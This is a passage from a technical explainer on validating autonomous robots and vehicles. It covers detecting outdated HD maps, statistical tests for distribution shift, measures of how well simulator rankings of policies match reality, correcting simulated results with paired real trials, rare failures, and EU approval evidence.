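These figures cover urban streets that the fleet visited at least five times. When the researchers included tiles with as few as one visit, the figure for Pittsburgh fell to 5.2, presumably because a single visit is often not enough to detect a change. If the rates stayed constant, a two-year-old map would be stale in about 3 per cent of tiles in Pittsburgh and 0.3 per cent in Palo Alto.

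A car encountered a changed tile about once in every 18,124 times it entered a tile, or about once every 540 km at 30 m per tile. This rate is much lower than the city figures because it counts every pass through a tile, including those before the change. Lambert and Hays calculate that US drivers could meet 9.5 billion changes a year, but they call this an upper bound because it assumes that highways change as often as city streets.

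### Training a detector on altered maps

A few hundred real changes were not enough for both training and testing, so Lambert and Hays used them only for validation and testing. For training, they took recordings with correct maps and altered the maps, which is much easier than faking sensor data. They removed lane markings, changed their colour, switched them between dashed and solid, added bicycle lanes, and removed or inserted pedestrian crossings.

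The program that made these alterations followed rules to keep them plausible. An inserted crossing had to run straight across the road, be 2 to 4 m wide and barely overlap any other crossing. The program also favoured junctions, where most crossings are. It altered lane markings along several connected stretches of a lane, since road crews rarely repaint just one.

The detector receives a camera image and a picture of the map drawn from the same viewpoint, and predicts whether they match. Some versions also receive another program's labels for the road surface and markings in the image. Lambert and Hays averaged the accuracy on changed and unchanged scenes, so random guessing scores 50 per cent.

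| What the detector receives | Artificial changes | Real changes |
|---|---|---|
| Front camera, labels and map | 84% | 73% |
| View from above, labels and map | 91% | 67% |
| Map alone, drawn from the front camera's viewpoint | 84% | 54% |

The detector that received only the map was in the same position as the engineer with two sets of identical records. It still scored 84 per cent on artificial changes because it learned to spot signs of tampering, such as a crossing on only one side of a junction. An outdated map was once correct, so it usually has no such signs, and the detector did little better than guessing on real changes. It may have done slightly better than guessing because some real roadworks remove an irregularity, such as by adding a junction's missing crossings.

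The best detector also scored 84 per cent on artificial changes, no better than the one without a camera, but on real changes the two differed by 19 percentage points. A developer who tested only on artificial changes could not have told whether the camera helped.

Training on altered maps transferred to real roads, but the best detector missed 28 per cent of changed scenes and raised false alarms in 26 per cent of unchanged ones. Lambert and Hays considered it far from accurate enough for use in a car.

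### Later results on map changes

Some objects, such as traffic signals, are easier to check than lanes. *Diff-Net* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) tested a detector for new, missing and moved signals on 44 video clips of real changes in four Chinese cities. The detector classified 81 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 56 per cent for the conventional method, which first detects signals in the image and then compares them with the map. Using several successive frames accounted for about a third of the improvement. But every clip came from a place where a signal had changed, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms on ordinary roads.

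In *RTMap*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the data from *Trust, but Verify* to test whether their system could detect added and removed crossings. It recognised 48.9 per cent of changed scenes and 66 per cent of unchanged ones, an average of 57.4 per cent, compared with 54.1 per cent for the original method. The 73 per cent from 2021 came from a different test, so these lower averages don't mean that detectors have become worse. Ignoring the map elements that the system judged to be outdated still reduced the average sideways error in the car's estimated position from 16 to 13 cm.

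Other researchers have tried to correct the map directly. In *Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior-Informed HD Map Prediction Models*, Bateman, Xu and colleagues (2024) at the driverless-vehicle company Nuro trained software on maps they had damaged in seven ways, including a warp that moves neighbouring lanes and kerbs together, as a construction project might. They tested it on real changes by giving it the company's 2020 map and sensor data from late 2023, and used the 2023 map as the correct answer. They still found a substantial gap between performance on artificial damage and on real changes.

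*M3TR* (2024) attributes part of this gap to artificial changes that are not logically consistent with the sensor data. Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025) add that scripts don't reproduce how real changes occur together, so they altered the training maps in their *ArgoTweak* dataset by hand. For testing, they used real changes from *Trust, but Verify* and drew the correct new maps, which that dataset lacked.

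Updating a map can be difficult even after a change has been found, as Lin, Chin and colleagues (2025) show in *SceneEdited* for three-dimensional maps made of laser points. They created more than 2,000 outdated versions of some 850 street scenes by adding and removing over 23,000 objects, including signs, trees and buildings. They gave the software the exact parts of each camera image that had changed, so the experiment measures only how well it can update a map. Three programs that reconstruct shapes from images added the missing objects with a median error of about 11 m.

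Removing old objects was far more accurate, with a median error of 3 cm, but only for the parts a camera could see. If a tall building is gone and the camera's view ends at the third floor, the floors above stay on the map because the image doesn't show whether they are still there. Lin and colleagues used only artificial changes, so the best evidence about real changes still comes from a few hundred short recordings and from companies' private data.

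### Why most alarms can be false

Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms, because stale tiles are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 map tiles are stale, and a detector recognises 90 per cent of stale tiles but also raises an alarm on 5 per cent of current ones. It finds 90 of the 100 stale tiles and raises 495 false alarms on the other 9,900. By Bayes' rule:

P(stale | alarm) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.154

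Only about 15 per cent of the alarms are true. The best detector from *Trust, but Verify* scores 72 per cent on changed scenes and 74 per cent on unchanged ones, and with those scores less than 3 per cent of the alarms would be true.

Whether this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. The alarms would help a map owner who can send out a survey crew, because the crew could visit the 585 flagged tiles instead of all 10,000 and correct 90 of the 100 errors. Of the tiles without an alarm, 0.1 per cent would be stale, a tenth of the original share.

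The same detector would be useless in a car that stops at every alarm. Lambert and Hays measured a rate of one changed tile in 18,124, and at that rate only about one alarm in 1,000 would be true. The car would stop for a false alarm every 600 m on average.

Waiting for a second alarm on another trip helps if the errors on the two trips are independent. The detector then confirms 81 of the 100 stale tiles and only about 25 current ones, so 77 per cent of confirmed alarms are true. But worn paint or an unusual junction can trigger a false alarm on every trip. If such lasting features cause half of the false alarms, about 254 current tiles trigger alarms on both trips, and only 24 per cent of confirmed alarms are true. A different kind of check would then be needed, such as sending a person to the site.

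### Testing whether new data differ from old

Map change detection compares one place with its record in the map. Engineers can also test whether a whole set of new data has the same statistics as the data they used to build a system. A two-sample test assumes that both sets come from the same distribution and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one.

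The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single quantity, such as the distance in a laser reading. For every possible distance, it compares the share of old and new readings below that distance, and it uses the largest difference, D. For two large samples of n readings each, D exceeds the following limit only about 5 per cent of the time if nothing has changed:

D > 1.36 √(2/n)

Suppose 20 per cent of the cart's readings in spring were below 1 m, compared with 35 per cent in December, and the difference is no larger at any other distance. With 200 readings from each season, the limit is 0.136, so the test detects the difference of 0.15. With 50 readings each, the limit is 0.27 and the test doesn't detect it. With 100,000 readings each, the limit is 0.006, so the test would also detect a difference of one percentage point, even if it had no effect on the cart. The result therefore depends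 on the amount of data as well as the size of the shift, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the shift is.

Testing each of the thousands of values in a camera image separately makes false alarms likely. If an engineer runs 100 independent tests that each have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99 per cent. The Bonferroni correction controls false alarms by dividing the 5 per cent by the number of tests. This makes small shifts harder to detect, so engineers usually reduce each image to a few numbers before testing.

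*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared several ways of detecting a shift between two sets of small images, including handwritten digits. The tests used samples of 10 to 10,000 images and changes such as adding noise, distorting images and removing examples of one class. The most successful method ran both sets through a classifier already trained for the task, then compared the probabilities it gave to each label. For the cart, that would mean comparing how often, and how confidently, the software returns "blocked" in spring and in December.

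Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. The engineer mixes scans from both seasons, trains on some of them and tests on the rest. If the seasons don't differ, the classifier can only guess, and it would correctly label at least 116 of 200 test scans, half from each season, less than 2 per cent of the time. Training uses up some of the data, but the engineer can then look at the scans that the classifier most confidently assigned to December and see what is new about them.

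Rabanser and colleagues found such classifiers useful for understanding a shift and judging whether it was harmful. Their tests detected a difference between the standard training and test sets of the handwritten digits, which researchers generally treat as equivalent. The classifier pointed to a real but harmless difference in the digit 6, which people had written at a slightly different angle in the two sets. Similarly, a change of season alters almost every image a driverless car records, but Lambert and Hays wanted their detector to ignore it because the lanes stay where they are.

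Newer methods are designed to flag only harmful shifts. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) train additional classifiers to agree with one another on the old data but disagree on the new. If the classifiers can disagree unusually often, the old data leave the correct labels for the new data uncertain. The method needs no labels for the new data and works with fairly small samples, but it is designed for covariate shift.

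*Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a method for testing whether a system's error rate has risen by more than an acceptable amount. The method allows continuous monitoring while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit. An ordinary test repeated every day at the 5 per cent level would raise a false alarm about every three weeks. But measuring the error rate requires correct labels for new data.

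### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a bound that separates what an engineer can estimate without new labels from what requires them. Let h be the cart's current rule for labelling scans as "clear" or "blocked". The bound on its error rate in the new data is:

error_new(h) ≤ error_old(h) + ½d + λ

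The term ½d is the largest difference, between old and new data, in how often any two rules of the same type disagree. The last term, λ, is the lowest total of old and new error that any single rule of this type can achieve. If h* is the rule that achieves it, the proof takes three steps:

1. On a new scan, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two rules disagree. Therefore error_new(h) is at most error_new(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on new data.
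2. That rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on old data.
3. On an old scan, the two rules can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most error_old(h) + error_old(h*).

Adding these together gives the bound, because error_old(h*) + error_new(h*) is λ.

The engineer can estimate error_old(h) from the labelled spring scans. Unlabelled scans from both seasons are enough to estimate d, because checking whether two rules disagree doesn't require the right answer. A classifier trained to distinguish old scans from new ones gives a rough estimate of d. But λ includes an error rate on the new data, so estimating it requires new labels.

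When the warehouse replaced its steel doors with strip curtains, a flat laser return came to mean "clear" instead of "blocked". If the curtains produce the same returns as the closed doors did, in 8 per cent of scans, and the current rule is wrong on another 2 per cent for other reasons, the error rate rises from 2 to 10 per cent. But the new scans have the same statistics as the old ones, so d is zero and no two-sample test or classifier can detect a difference.

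The whole increase comes from λ. Any rule must give flat returns the same label in both seasons, so it must be wrong about them in one season. Even if it made no other mistakes, its error rates in the two seasons would add up to 8 per cent, so λ is 8 per cent. The bound is then 2 + 0 + 8 = 10 per cent, which equals the true error rate. An engineer who assumed that λ was close to zero would have expected an error rate of 2 per cent.

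This assumption can be reasonable under covariate shift, because one flexible rule may then work well in both seasons. But unlabelled scans can't confirm it, because they would be the same in a December with steel doors as in one with curtains, just as the two warehouses had the same records.

The number of new labels needed depends on how common the affected scans are. If 8 per cent of scans contain a flat return from a curtain, an employee who checks 36 randomly chosen scans against the actual aisles has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one scan in 10,000 were affected, the employee would have to check about 30,000 for the same chance. A second source can make the search much shorter. For example, the employee could use an order for plastic curtains in the maintenance log to decide which aisles to visit first.

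## Checking a simulator against real trials

Engineers judge a simulator by its predictions because much of it, such as its approximation of contact, has no real counterpart that anyone could measure directly. They can't check it entry by entry, as they could check a map against a building. Instead, they run the simulator and the real robot side by side to see whether the simulator reproduces the robot's motion, ranks competing policies in the right order, and predicts how often a policy will fail.

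A simulator can be accurate enough for one purpose but not for another. In the cart example, the simulated stopping distance was only 3 cm too short, but that error made the cart hit the packing station on every real trip. In another invented example, three policies for the cart succeed on 30, 50 and 70 per cent of real trips and on 50, 70 and 90 per cent of simulated ones. The simulator ranks the policies correctly but overestimates each success rate by 20 percentage points.

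### Replaying the same commands

To test simulated motion, engineers record the commands the real robot receives, when it receives them and how it moves. They then start the simulated robot in the same state, give it the same commands at the same times and compare the two paths. The replay does not use the policy, so any difference between the paths must come from the simulated physics or the starting state.

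Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, used such replays to adjust a simulated robot arm. Their measure of position error is the average distance between the real and simulated gripper:

position error = (1/N) Σ ‖xᵢ − xᵢ′‖

Here xᵢ is the real position at step i, xᵢ′ is the simulated one and N is the number of steps. A similar formula measures the error in the gripper's orientation. When the researchers copied the stiffness and damping settings from the real controller, the simulated arm strayed from the recorded path and missed a drink can that the real arm had picked up. They then searched for the settings that gave the smallest error, and with those the simulated arm picked up the can.

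The way a simulated run differs from a real one over time can point to the cause. In an earlier example, a friction coefficient of 0.40 with no delay and one of 0.50 with a 50-millisecond delay both gave a stopping distance of 51 cm from 2 m/s. A recording of the cart's speed during a single stop can distinguish the two cases. With the delay, the speed stays at 2 m/s for 50 milliseconds and then falls steeply, and the cart stops after 0.46 seconds. Without the delay, the speed starts to fall immediately but more gradually, and the cart stops after 0.51 seconds.

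Engineers also need to know how much the real robot's behavior varies when it repeats the same commands. If five real stops with identical commands end up to 2 cm apart, a simulated stop within that range is as close a match as they can expect. Some differences will remain because, as Aljalbout and colleagues point out, chaotic effects such as turbulence make some motion impossible to reproduce even with a perfect model.

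Small errors add up during a replay because nothing corrects them. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) replayed the exact action sequences from 512 recorded drives in a learned driving simulator. The predictions stayed close to the recordings over short stretches but drifted over longer ones. In normal operation, a robot keeps measuring where it is and adjusts, so a simulator that drifts in a long replay may still be good enough for testing a policy that corrects itself.

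Letting the controller react to the simulated motion doesn't fully solve this. In *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (2026), each predicted position of a path-following robot determined its next command. Prediction errors therefore affected the commands, but the test lacked the robot's usual sensor corrections. The paper warns that such a test can rank models poorly if its schedule of sensor updates differs from the real robot's.

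### The robots that slid along simulated walls

Developers often use a simulator to choose between policies, and for this they need the right order more than the right motion. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed a measure for this purpose, the sim-to-real correlation coefficient (SRCC). If policy i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all policies, then:

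SRCC = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √( Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² )

This is the ordinary Pearson correlation, with each policy as one data point. A value of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, so a gain in simulation always comes with a proportional gain in reality. A value near 0 means the simulated scores don't help predict the real ones.

The researchers set up cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 m laboratory room, in three layouts, and scanned each layout to make a virtual copy. They tested nine navigation policies, which differed in their sensors and in the details of the simulator used to train them. Each policy drove a small wheeled robot along five routes in each layout, three times per route, and did the same in the virtual copy. That made 810 runs, and the 405 on the real robot took 40.5 hours.

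With essentially the same simulator settings as a 2019 navigation competition, the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC) for success rates was 0.18. Nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. A second score, which also rewards short routes, gave an SRCC of 0.603, but simulation still ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order. The competition had taken place entirely in simulation, so it might have had a different winner on real robots.

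One cause was how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that drove into a wall slid along it, whereas the real robot's bump sensors made it stop. The simulator also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, even where that line cut through a wall. Policies had learned to use this, and some of their routes measured shorter than the shortest possible route.

Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. They didn't retrain the policies. With sliding off and no random error, the SRCC rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the score that includes route length, and the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell to five. The best setting had no random error, which is odd because real robots never move exactly as commanded. The researchers suspect that their error model did not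 match the real robot.

These correlations are uncertain because each is based on only nine policies. The 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 0.41 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.844, and −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18. The researchers also chose the best settings using results from the same nine policies in the same room, so the SRCC for new policies would probably be lower. The evidence of sliding is much firmer, because the recorded paths show the robots going through walls.

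### The ranking measure in SIMPLER

Li and colleagues describe two weaknesses of the Pearson correlation as a test of ranking. It penalises a simulator that ranks the policies correctly if its scores don't have a straight-line relationship with the real ones. It can also change drastically with small chance differences in the real trials when all the policies are about equally good. A rank correlation removes the first weakness but treats every swapped pair of policies alike.

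Their alternative, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), counts a swapped pair by how much the swap matters. For policies i and j with real scores Rᵢ and Rⱼ:

violation(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order, otherwise 0

MMRV = the average over all policies i of the largest violation(i, j)

Suppose three policies succeed on 80, 75 and 30 per cent of real trips. A simulator that swaps the top two has violations of 0.05, 0.05 and 0, and an MMRV of 0.03. One that swaps the bottom two has violations of 0, 0.45 and 0.45, and an MMRV of 0.30. Spearman's rank correlation is 0.5 for both, because each has one pair in the wrong order. But a developer who trusts the first simulator loses at most 5 percentage points of success, while one who trusts the second may keep a policy that fails on most trips.

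The researchers applied both measures to SIMPLER, their set of simulated copies of common robot workspaces. They took policies trained on real recordings and tested them in simulation, the reverse of the usual direction. The table gives averages for six policies on three kinds of task: picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing drawers.

| Basis for ranking the policies | MMRV (lower is better) | Pearson correlation |
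|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting a human operator's recorded actions | 0.375 | 0.308 |
| Simulation with heavily varied appearance | 0.143 | 0.778 |
| Simulation matched to photographs of the real scene | 0.056 | 0.924 |

A policy's error in predicting recorded actions was a poor guide to its performance in real trials, although developers commonly use this error to choose between models and measuring it needs no simulator. Varying the simulator's appearance often helps in training, but for testing it was less useful than matching the appearance of the real scene. These policies had learned from real images, and the variations made the simulated images less like them.

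More realism did not always help. In tests with drawers, the MMRV was 0.087 with the original simulated images. It rose to 0.142 when only the background and the drawer matched the photographs, and fell to 0.050 when the robot matched too. Li and colleagues suspect that an inconsistent picture degrades the policies' performance more than a uniformly artificial one. Even in the best version, simulated and real success rates differed by 13.6 points on average.

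In another of their experiments, the simulator ranked policies less accurately when it reproduced the arm's motion less accurately. They ranked policies for picking up a can using three versions of the arm's settings, which had replay errors of 0.131, 0.267 and 0.432. The corresponding MMRVs were 0.031, 0.070 and 0.100. These results suggest that a replay is an easy early check, though three settings on one task can't establish a general rule.

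The researchers also used SIMPLER to make a prediction before they had real results. In simulation, a policy called Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colour and texture of the robot's arm, more so than another policy, RT-1-X. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in several kinds of gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance again fell more than RT-1-X's.

### Later comparisons of rankings

A simulator's rankings hold in reality only if the simulator resembles the place of use. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared image-processing networks for robots on a general simulated benchmark and on real robots. It found an SRCC of −0.475, meaning that the networks that did better in simulation tended to do worse in reality. In simulations that copied the real tasks, the SRCC was 0.895.

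Some recent simulators match real results even more closely. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared its simulated scores with results on 752 real picking tasks from RoboArena, a network of evaluators who test robot policies. The Pearson correlation was 0.96 and the rank correlation was 0.98. The correlations for opening and closing tasks were also positive, but less certain because there were fewer real trials. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for four types of policy on three tasks.

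Results for simulators learned from video are more mixed. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), the correlation with real success ranged from 0.61 to 0.69 for three versions of a learned simulator. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that its learned simulator and an earlier one both made tasks look easier than they were, although its own ranked the policies closer to their real order. Both papers compared only three policies, and a random ranking of three policies has a one in six chance of being correct.

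The real scores in such comparisons are uncertain too. *Persistent Robot World Models* used five real trials for each policy and task, and many robotics papers use about 20. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a success rate of 60 per cent from one of 70 per cent takes about 356 independent trials per policy, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If a simulator ranks two such policies in the opposite order from 20 real trials of each, the simulator's ranking may therefore be the correct one.

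*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, cites one team that settled on 50 real trials and 200 simulated ones per policy, task and condition, though without deriving these numbers. It also describes an approach that needs fewer trials, in which evaluators score how far the robot got and stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. Establishing one difference took 80 trials using successes and failures, but 18 using graded scores. Graded scores are a useful substitute only if the developer cares about progress, because a robot that always nearly finishes can get a high score without completing any deliveries.

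### Driving tests repeated on a track

A correct ranking of policies doesn't show whether a car running one of them will hit a pedestrian. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested whether safe and unsafe results in a simulator carried over to a real car. They built a virtual copy of part of a test track in Concord, California, and ran the same driving software, Baidu's Apollo 3.5, in the simulator and in a Lincoln sedan.

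The study used a single scenario, in which a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then walks on. Versions of the scenario differed in the delay before the pedestrian set off, the distance walked before stopping and the length of the pause. A run was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. About 2 per cent of the 1,294 simulated versions were unsafe.

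The researchers repeated seven versions on the track, several times each, using a pedestrian dummy on a moving platform. In simulation, two of the versions had been unsafe, three had been safe but similar to unsafe ones, and two had been comfortably safe.

| Simulated result | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe versions | 10 | 1 |
| Comfortably safe | 5 | 0 |

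The real trials matched 5 of the 8 unsafe results from simulation and 14 of the 15 safe ones. If the simulated results had been unrelated to the real ones, at least 5 of the 6 unsafe real runs would have fallen among those 8 less than 1 per cent of the time. This calculation treats the runs as independent, but repeated runs of the same version are not fully independent.

Individual runs could differ greatly from the simulation. In one version that was safe in simulation, with a minimum distance of 5.85 m, the real car came within 1.94 m of the pedestrian. Another version produced minimum distances from 3 to 14 m in five track runs. In the one collision, the software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The researchers attribute four of the other five unsafe runs to planning, mostly because the car alternated between giving way and going ahead. They attribute the fifth to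 a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk.

To find out how much of the difference came from the simulator, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs five times each, using the pedestrian's actual timing. After allowing for differences in timing, the real and simulated paths were on average 0.9 to 1.4 m apart, several times the 0.2 to 0.4 m between repeated simulations. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope.

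These results can't be turned into a failure rate for the scenario. If the track results held for all 1,294 versions, about 1.3 per cent of versions would be unsafe in simulation and fail in reality (5/8 of 2 per cent), while 6.5 per cent would be safe in simulation and fail in reality (1/15 of 98 per cent). Most real failures would then come from versions that looked safe in simulation. But the 6.5 per cent figure rests on a single failed run, and the researchers picked two-thirds of the safe runs from versions close to failure. To estimate a rate, engineers have to choose the real trials at random from the conditions they care about.

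### Correcting simulated runs with a few real trials

Suppose a new policy for the cart succeeds in 85 per cent of 1,000 simulated deliveries. Engineers then pick 50 deliveries at random and run each one in both the warehouse and the simulator, with the same load, route and obstacles.

| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 34 | 8 |
| Simulated failure | 1 | 7 |

The policy succeeded in 42 of the 50 simulated deliveries, or 84 per cent, and in 35 of the real ones, or 70 per cent. The two results differed in nine pairs. If the simulator were as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would happen only about 4 per cent of the time, so it is probably too optimistic. (This comparison of the mismatched pairs is called McNemar's test.)

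The pairs also show by how much to correct the larger set of simulated runs:

corrected estimate = 85% + (70% − 84%) = 71%

The uncertainty has two parts. For each pair, take the real result minus the simulated one, which is −1 in eight pairs, +1 in one and 0 in the rest. The variance of these differences is 9/50 − 0.14², or 0.160. Dividing by 50 pairs and taking the square root gives a standard error of 5.7 points for the correction. The 1,000 simulated runs have a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000), or 1.1 points. Together:

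√(5.7² + 1.1²) = 5.8 points

The 50 real trials alone give an estimate of 70 per cent with a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30 / 50), or 6.5 points. The simulated runs reduced the standard error by only 0.7 points. The engineers could have achieved the same reduction with 13 more real deliveries and no simulator.

The 1,000 runs added so little because they reduce only the smaller part of the uncertainty. A million runs would reduce the total only to 5.7 points, because the correction would still be based on 50 pairs. Doubling the pairs to 100 would reduce the total to 4.2 points.

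How much simulation can help depends on how often the two results agree delivery by delivery. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give a formula for a slightly better estimate, which multiplies the simulated results by a weight before using them. With n pairs, k further simulated runs and a correlation ρ between the real and simulated results within pairs, the smallest possible variance is:

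variance = (variance of one real trial / n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n))

For the cart, ρ is 0.55, and the formula gives a standard error of 5.5 points. As k grows, the last factor approaches 1 − ρ², or 0.70, so even unlimited simulation can't remove more than 30 per cent of the variance. If ρ were 0.9, the same 1,000 runs would have cut the standard error to 3.1 points.

This formula doesn't include the simulator's average error. A simulator that is always 14 points too optimistic can be very useful if nearly all the deliveries that fail in reality also fail in simulation, but a simulator is useless if it fails on the wrong deliveries, even when its success rate is exactly right. If the cart's simulated and real results had been unrelated, about 18 of the 50 pairs would have differed instead of nine, and the simple correction would have had a standard error of 8.4 points, worse than ignoring the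 simulator.

A high SRCC doesn't guarantee a useful correction, because the SRCC compares average scores across policies, while the correction depends on agreement across individual trials of one policy. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) notes that learned simulators can rank policies correctly and still do little to reduce the uncertainty of real trials.

### Real robots tested this way

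Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried the method on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they wanted to know how well it would handle other objects. They used 60 paired tests and up to 700 additional simulated ones, and gave credit for partial success.

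The correlation within pairs was 0.72. The confidence interval for the average score shrank from 0.187 to 0.16, and the method needed over 25 per cent fewer real trials for the same precision. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, it needed over 20 per cent fewer. To get these correlations, the researchers gave the real and simulated policies the same random seed, and for each real starting position they averaged 20 simulated attempts from positions within a 2 cm square.

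Without one of the four starting positions, the correlation for the second policy fell to about −0.05 and the simulator no longer helped. That position was hard in both simulation and reality, so it apparently accounted for most of the agreement. The simulator's results separated the hard position from the easy ones but did not predict which objects would cause trouble in the easy positions.

The guarantee also assumes that the extra simulated tests come from the same mixture of conditions as the paired tests. Badithela and colleagues took the extra objects from a different collection and removed kinds that had no real counterpart, which gives a reasonable approximation but not a random sample. In the cart's case, if the 1,000 simulated deliveries had been easier than the 50 paired ones and had succeeded 95 per cent of the time, the corrected estimate would have been 81 per cent. More simulated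 runs would have made that figure look more precise without correcting it. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a safer procedure for robot manipulation, in which researchers draw all the test conditions from one distribution, then choose at random which of them to repeat on the real robot.

Luo and colleagues tested their version on driving and on a four-legged robot, and report that it consistently reduced uncertainty. They also train a program to predict the real result from the simulated one and features of the situation. This can raise the correlation, but the training uses up some of the pairs. Badithela and colleagues object that this approach's intervals have no guarantee for small samples, because engineers must estimate the variance from the same few pairs. In their test, which used one simulator in place of reality, the intervals missed the true value more often as the researchers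 added simulated runs.

The method in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) lets engineers look at the results after every trial and stop when they know enough. It bets against each possible success rate, using simulators to help choose the bets. Repeated bets against a rate far from the true one build up winnings, and the method excludes the rate once those winnings pass a set limit. A bad simulator leads to poor bets and a wide interval of remaining rates, but the interval still contains the true rate with the promised probability.

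Chen and Weng's intervals were on average about 52 per cent narrower than those of other methods, and 32 per cent narrower with 30 real samples or fewer. Some of the tests used artificial data, so the improvement for a particular robot may be much smaller. Their earlier note, *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026), says that simple averages of real trials are especially inefficient when a few extreme outcomes account for much of the result.

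### Why rare failures need separate tests

Suppose that the floor near the loading dock is wet on some days, which makes the cart fail on 1 delivery in 1,000. The simulator has no wet floors, and its simulated cart fails on 1 delivery in 10,000 for other reasons. With 50 paired deliveries chosen at random, there is a 95 per cent chance that none includes a wet-floor failure. In that case, simulation and reality will almost certainly agree in every pair, so the correction will be zero and the estimate will stay at 1 failure in 10,000, although the true rate is 11 times as high.

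If the 50 pairs include a failure on the wet floor, the correction is 2 percentage points and the estimate is about 18 times too high. The method is right on average over many sets of 50 pairs, but no single set can give an estimate close to the truth.

The usual formula for the standard error is misleading here because it gives zero for a correction based on 50 matching pairs. At 95 per cent confidence, 50 matches are compatible with a mismatch in up to 5.8 per cent of deliveries. To bring that limit down to 1 in 1,000, the engineers would need about 3,000 pairs without a mismatch. *Physical AI* gives a similar figure for real trials alone, where the true success rate could still be as low as 83.2 per cent after 20 successes in 20 trials.

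Agreement on ordinary deliveries is also weak evidence because those deliveries may not involve the physical effects that the simulator leaves out. Trials on a dry floor can check the simulated friction, but they can't show how a film of water would change the results if the simulator doesn't include one. Learned simulators have a related problem because their training data contains few examples of rare events. The simulator in *Dreamer-SAC* predicted rewards accurately for ordinary lane-following but poorly for rare events.

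Luo and colleagues say that their method estimates averages, and that engineers also have to measure extreme outcomes and test known ways of failing. Searching the simulator for failures, as Fremont and colleagues did, is one good way to use scarce track time. Only 2 per cent of their simulated versions were unsafe, but their 23 track runs included eight of these, where a random selection would be expected to include fewer than one. However, such a search can find only failures that the simulator can produce.

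Engineers can deliberately create a rare condition for testing only if they already know about it. If they wet the floor by the dock and the cart fails in 20 of 50 real deliveries there, its failure rate on a wet floor is about 40 per cent. If the maintenance log shows that 1 delivery in 400 crosses a wet floor, this condition causes about 1 failure per 1,000 deliveries. The 50 trials give a rough estimate that would otherwise require thousands of randomly chosen deliveries.

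## What standards and regulators accept as evidence

A developer who has checked a simulator against real trials still has to convince others, usually a regulator or an independent assessor, that the system is safe to use. Real trials alone can rarely do this. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A developer would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet meets this target. A thousand vehicles running day and night would take almost three and a half years to complete those hours, and every software update in that time would raise the question of whether the earlier hours still count.

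Developers therefore rely on an argument in which much of the evidence comes from simulation:

1. The system was safe in every encoded case, meaning every situation that the developers simulated.
2. The encoded cases represent the operating domain.
3. The simulator is accurate where it matters, so its errors don't make an unsafe system look safe.
4. Nothing relevant has changed since the tests.
5. The system is therefore safe in its operating domain.

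Strong evidence for one premise can't make up for weak evidence for another. If an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each of the four premises and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four hold is only 81 per cent.

### Safe results in every simulated case

To support the claim that the system passed every case, the developer needs a record of each run, the exact software version and a rule that separates safe from unsafe results. The EU regulation supplies some of these rules. One concerns a vehicle that cuts in front of the automated car. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is longer than

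t = v/(2b) + r + q/2

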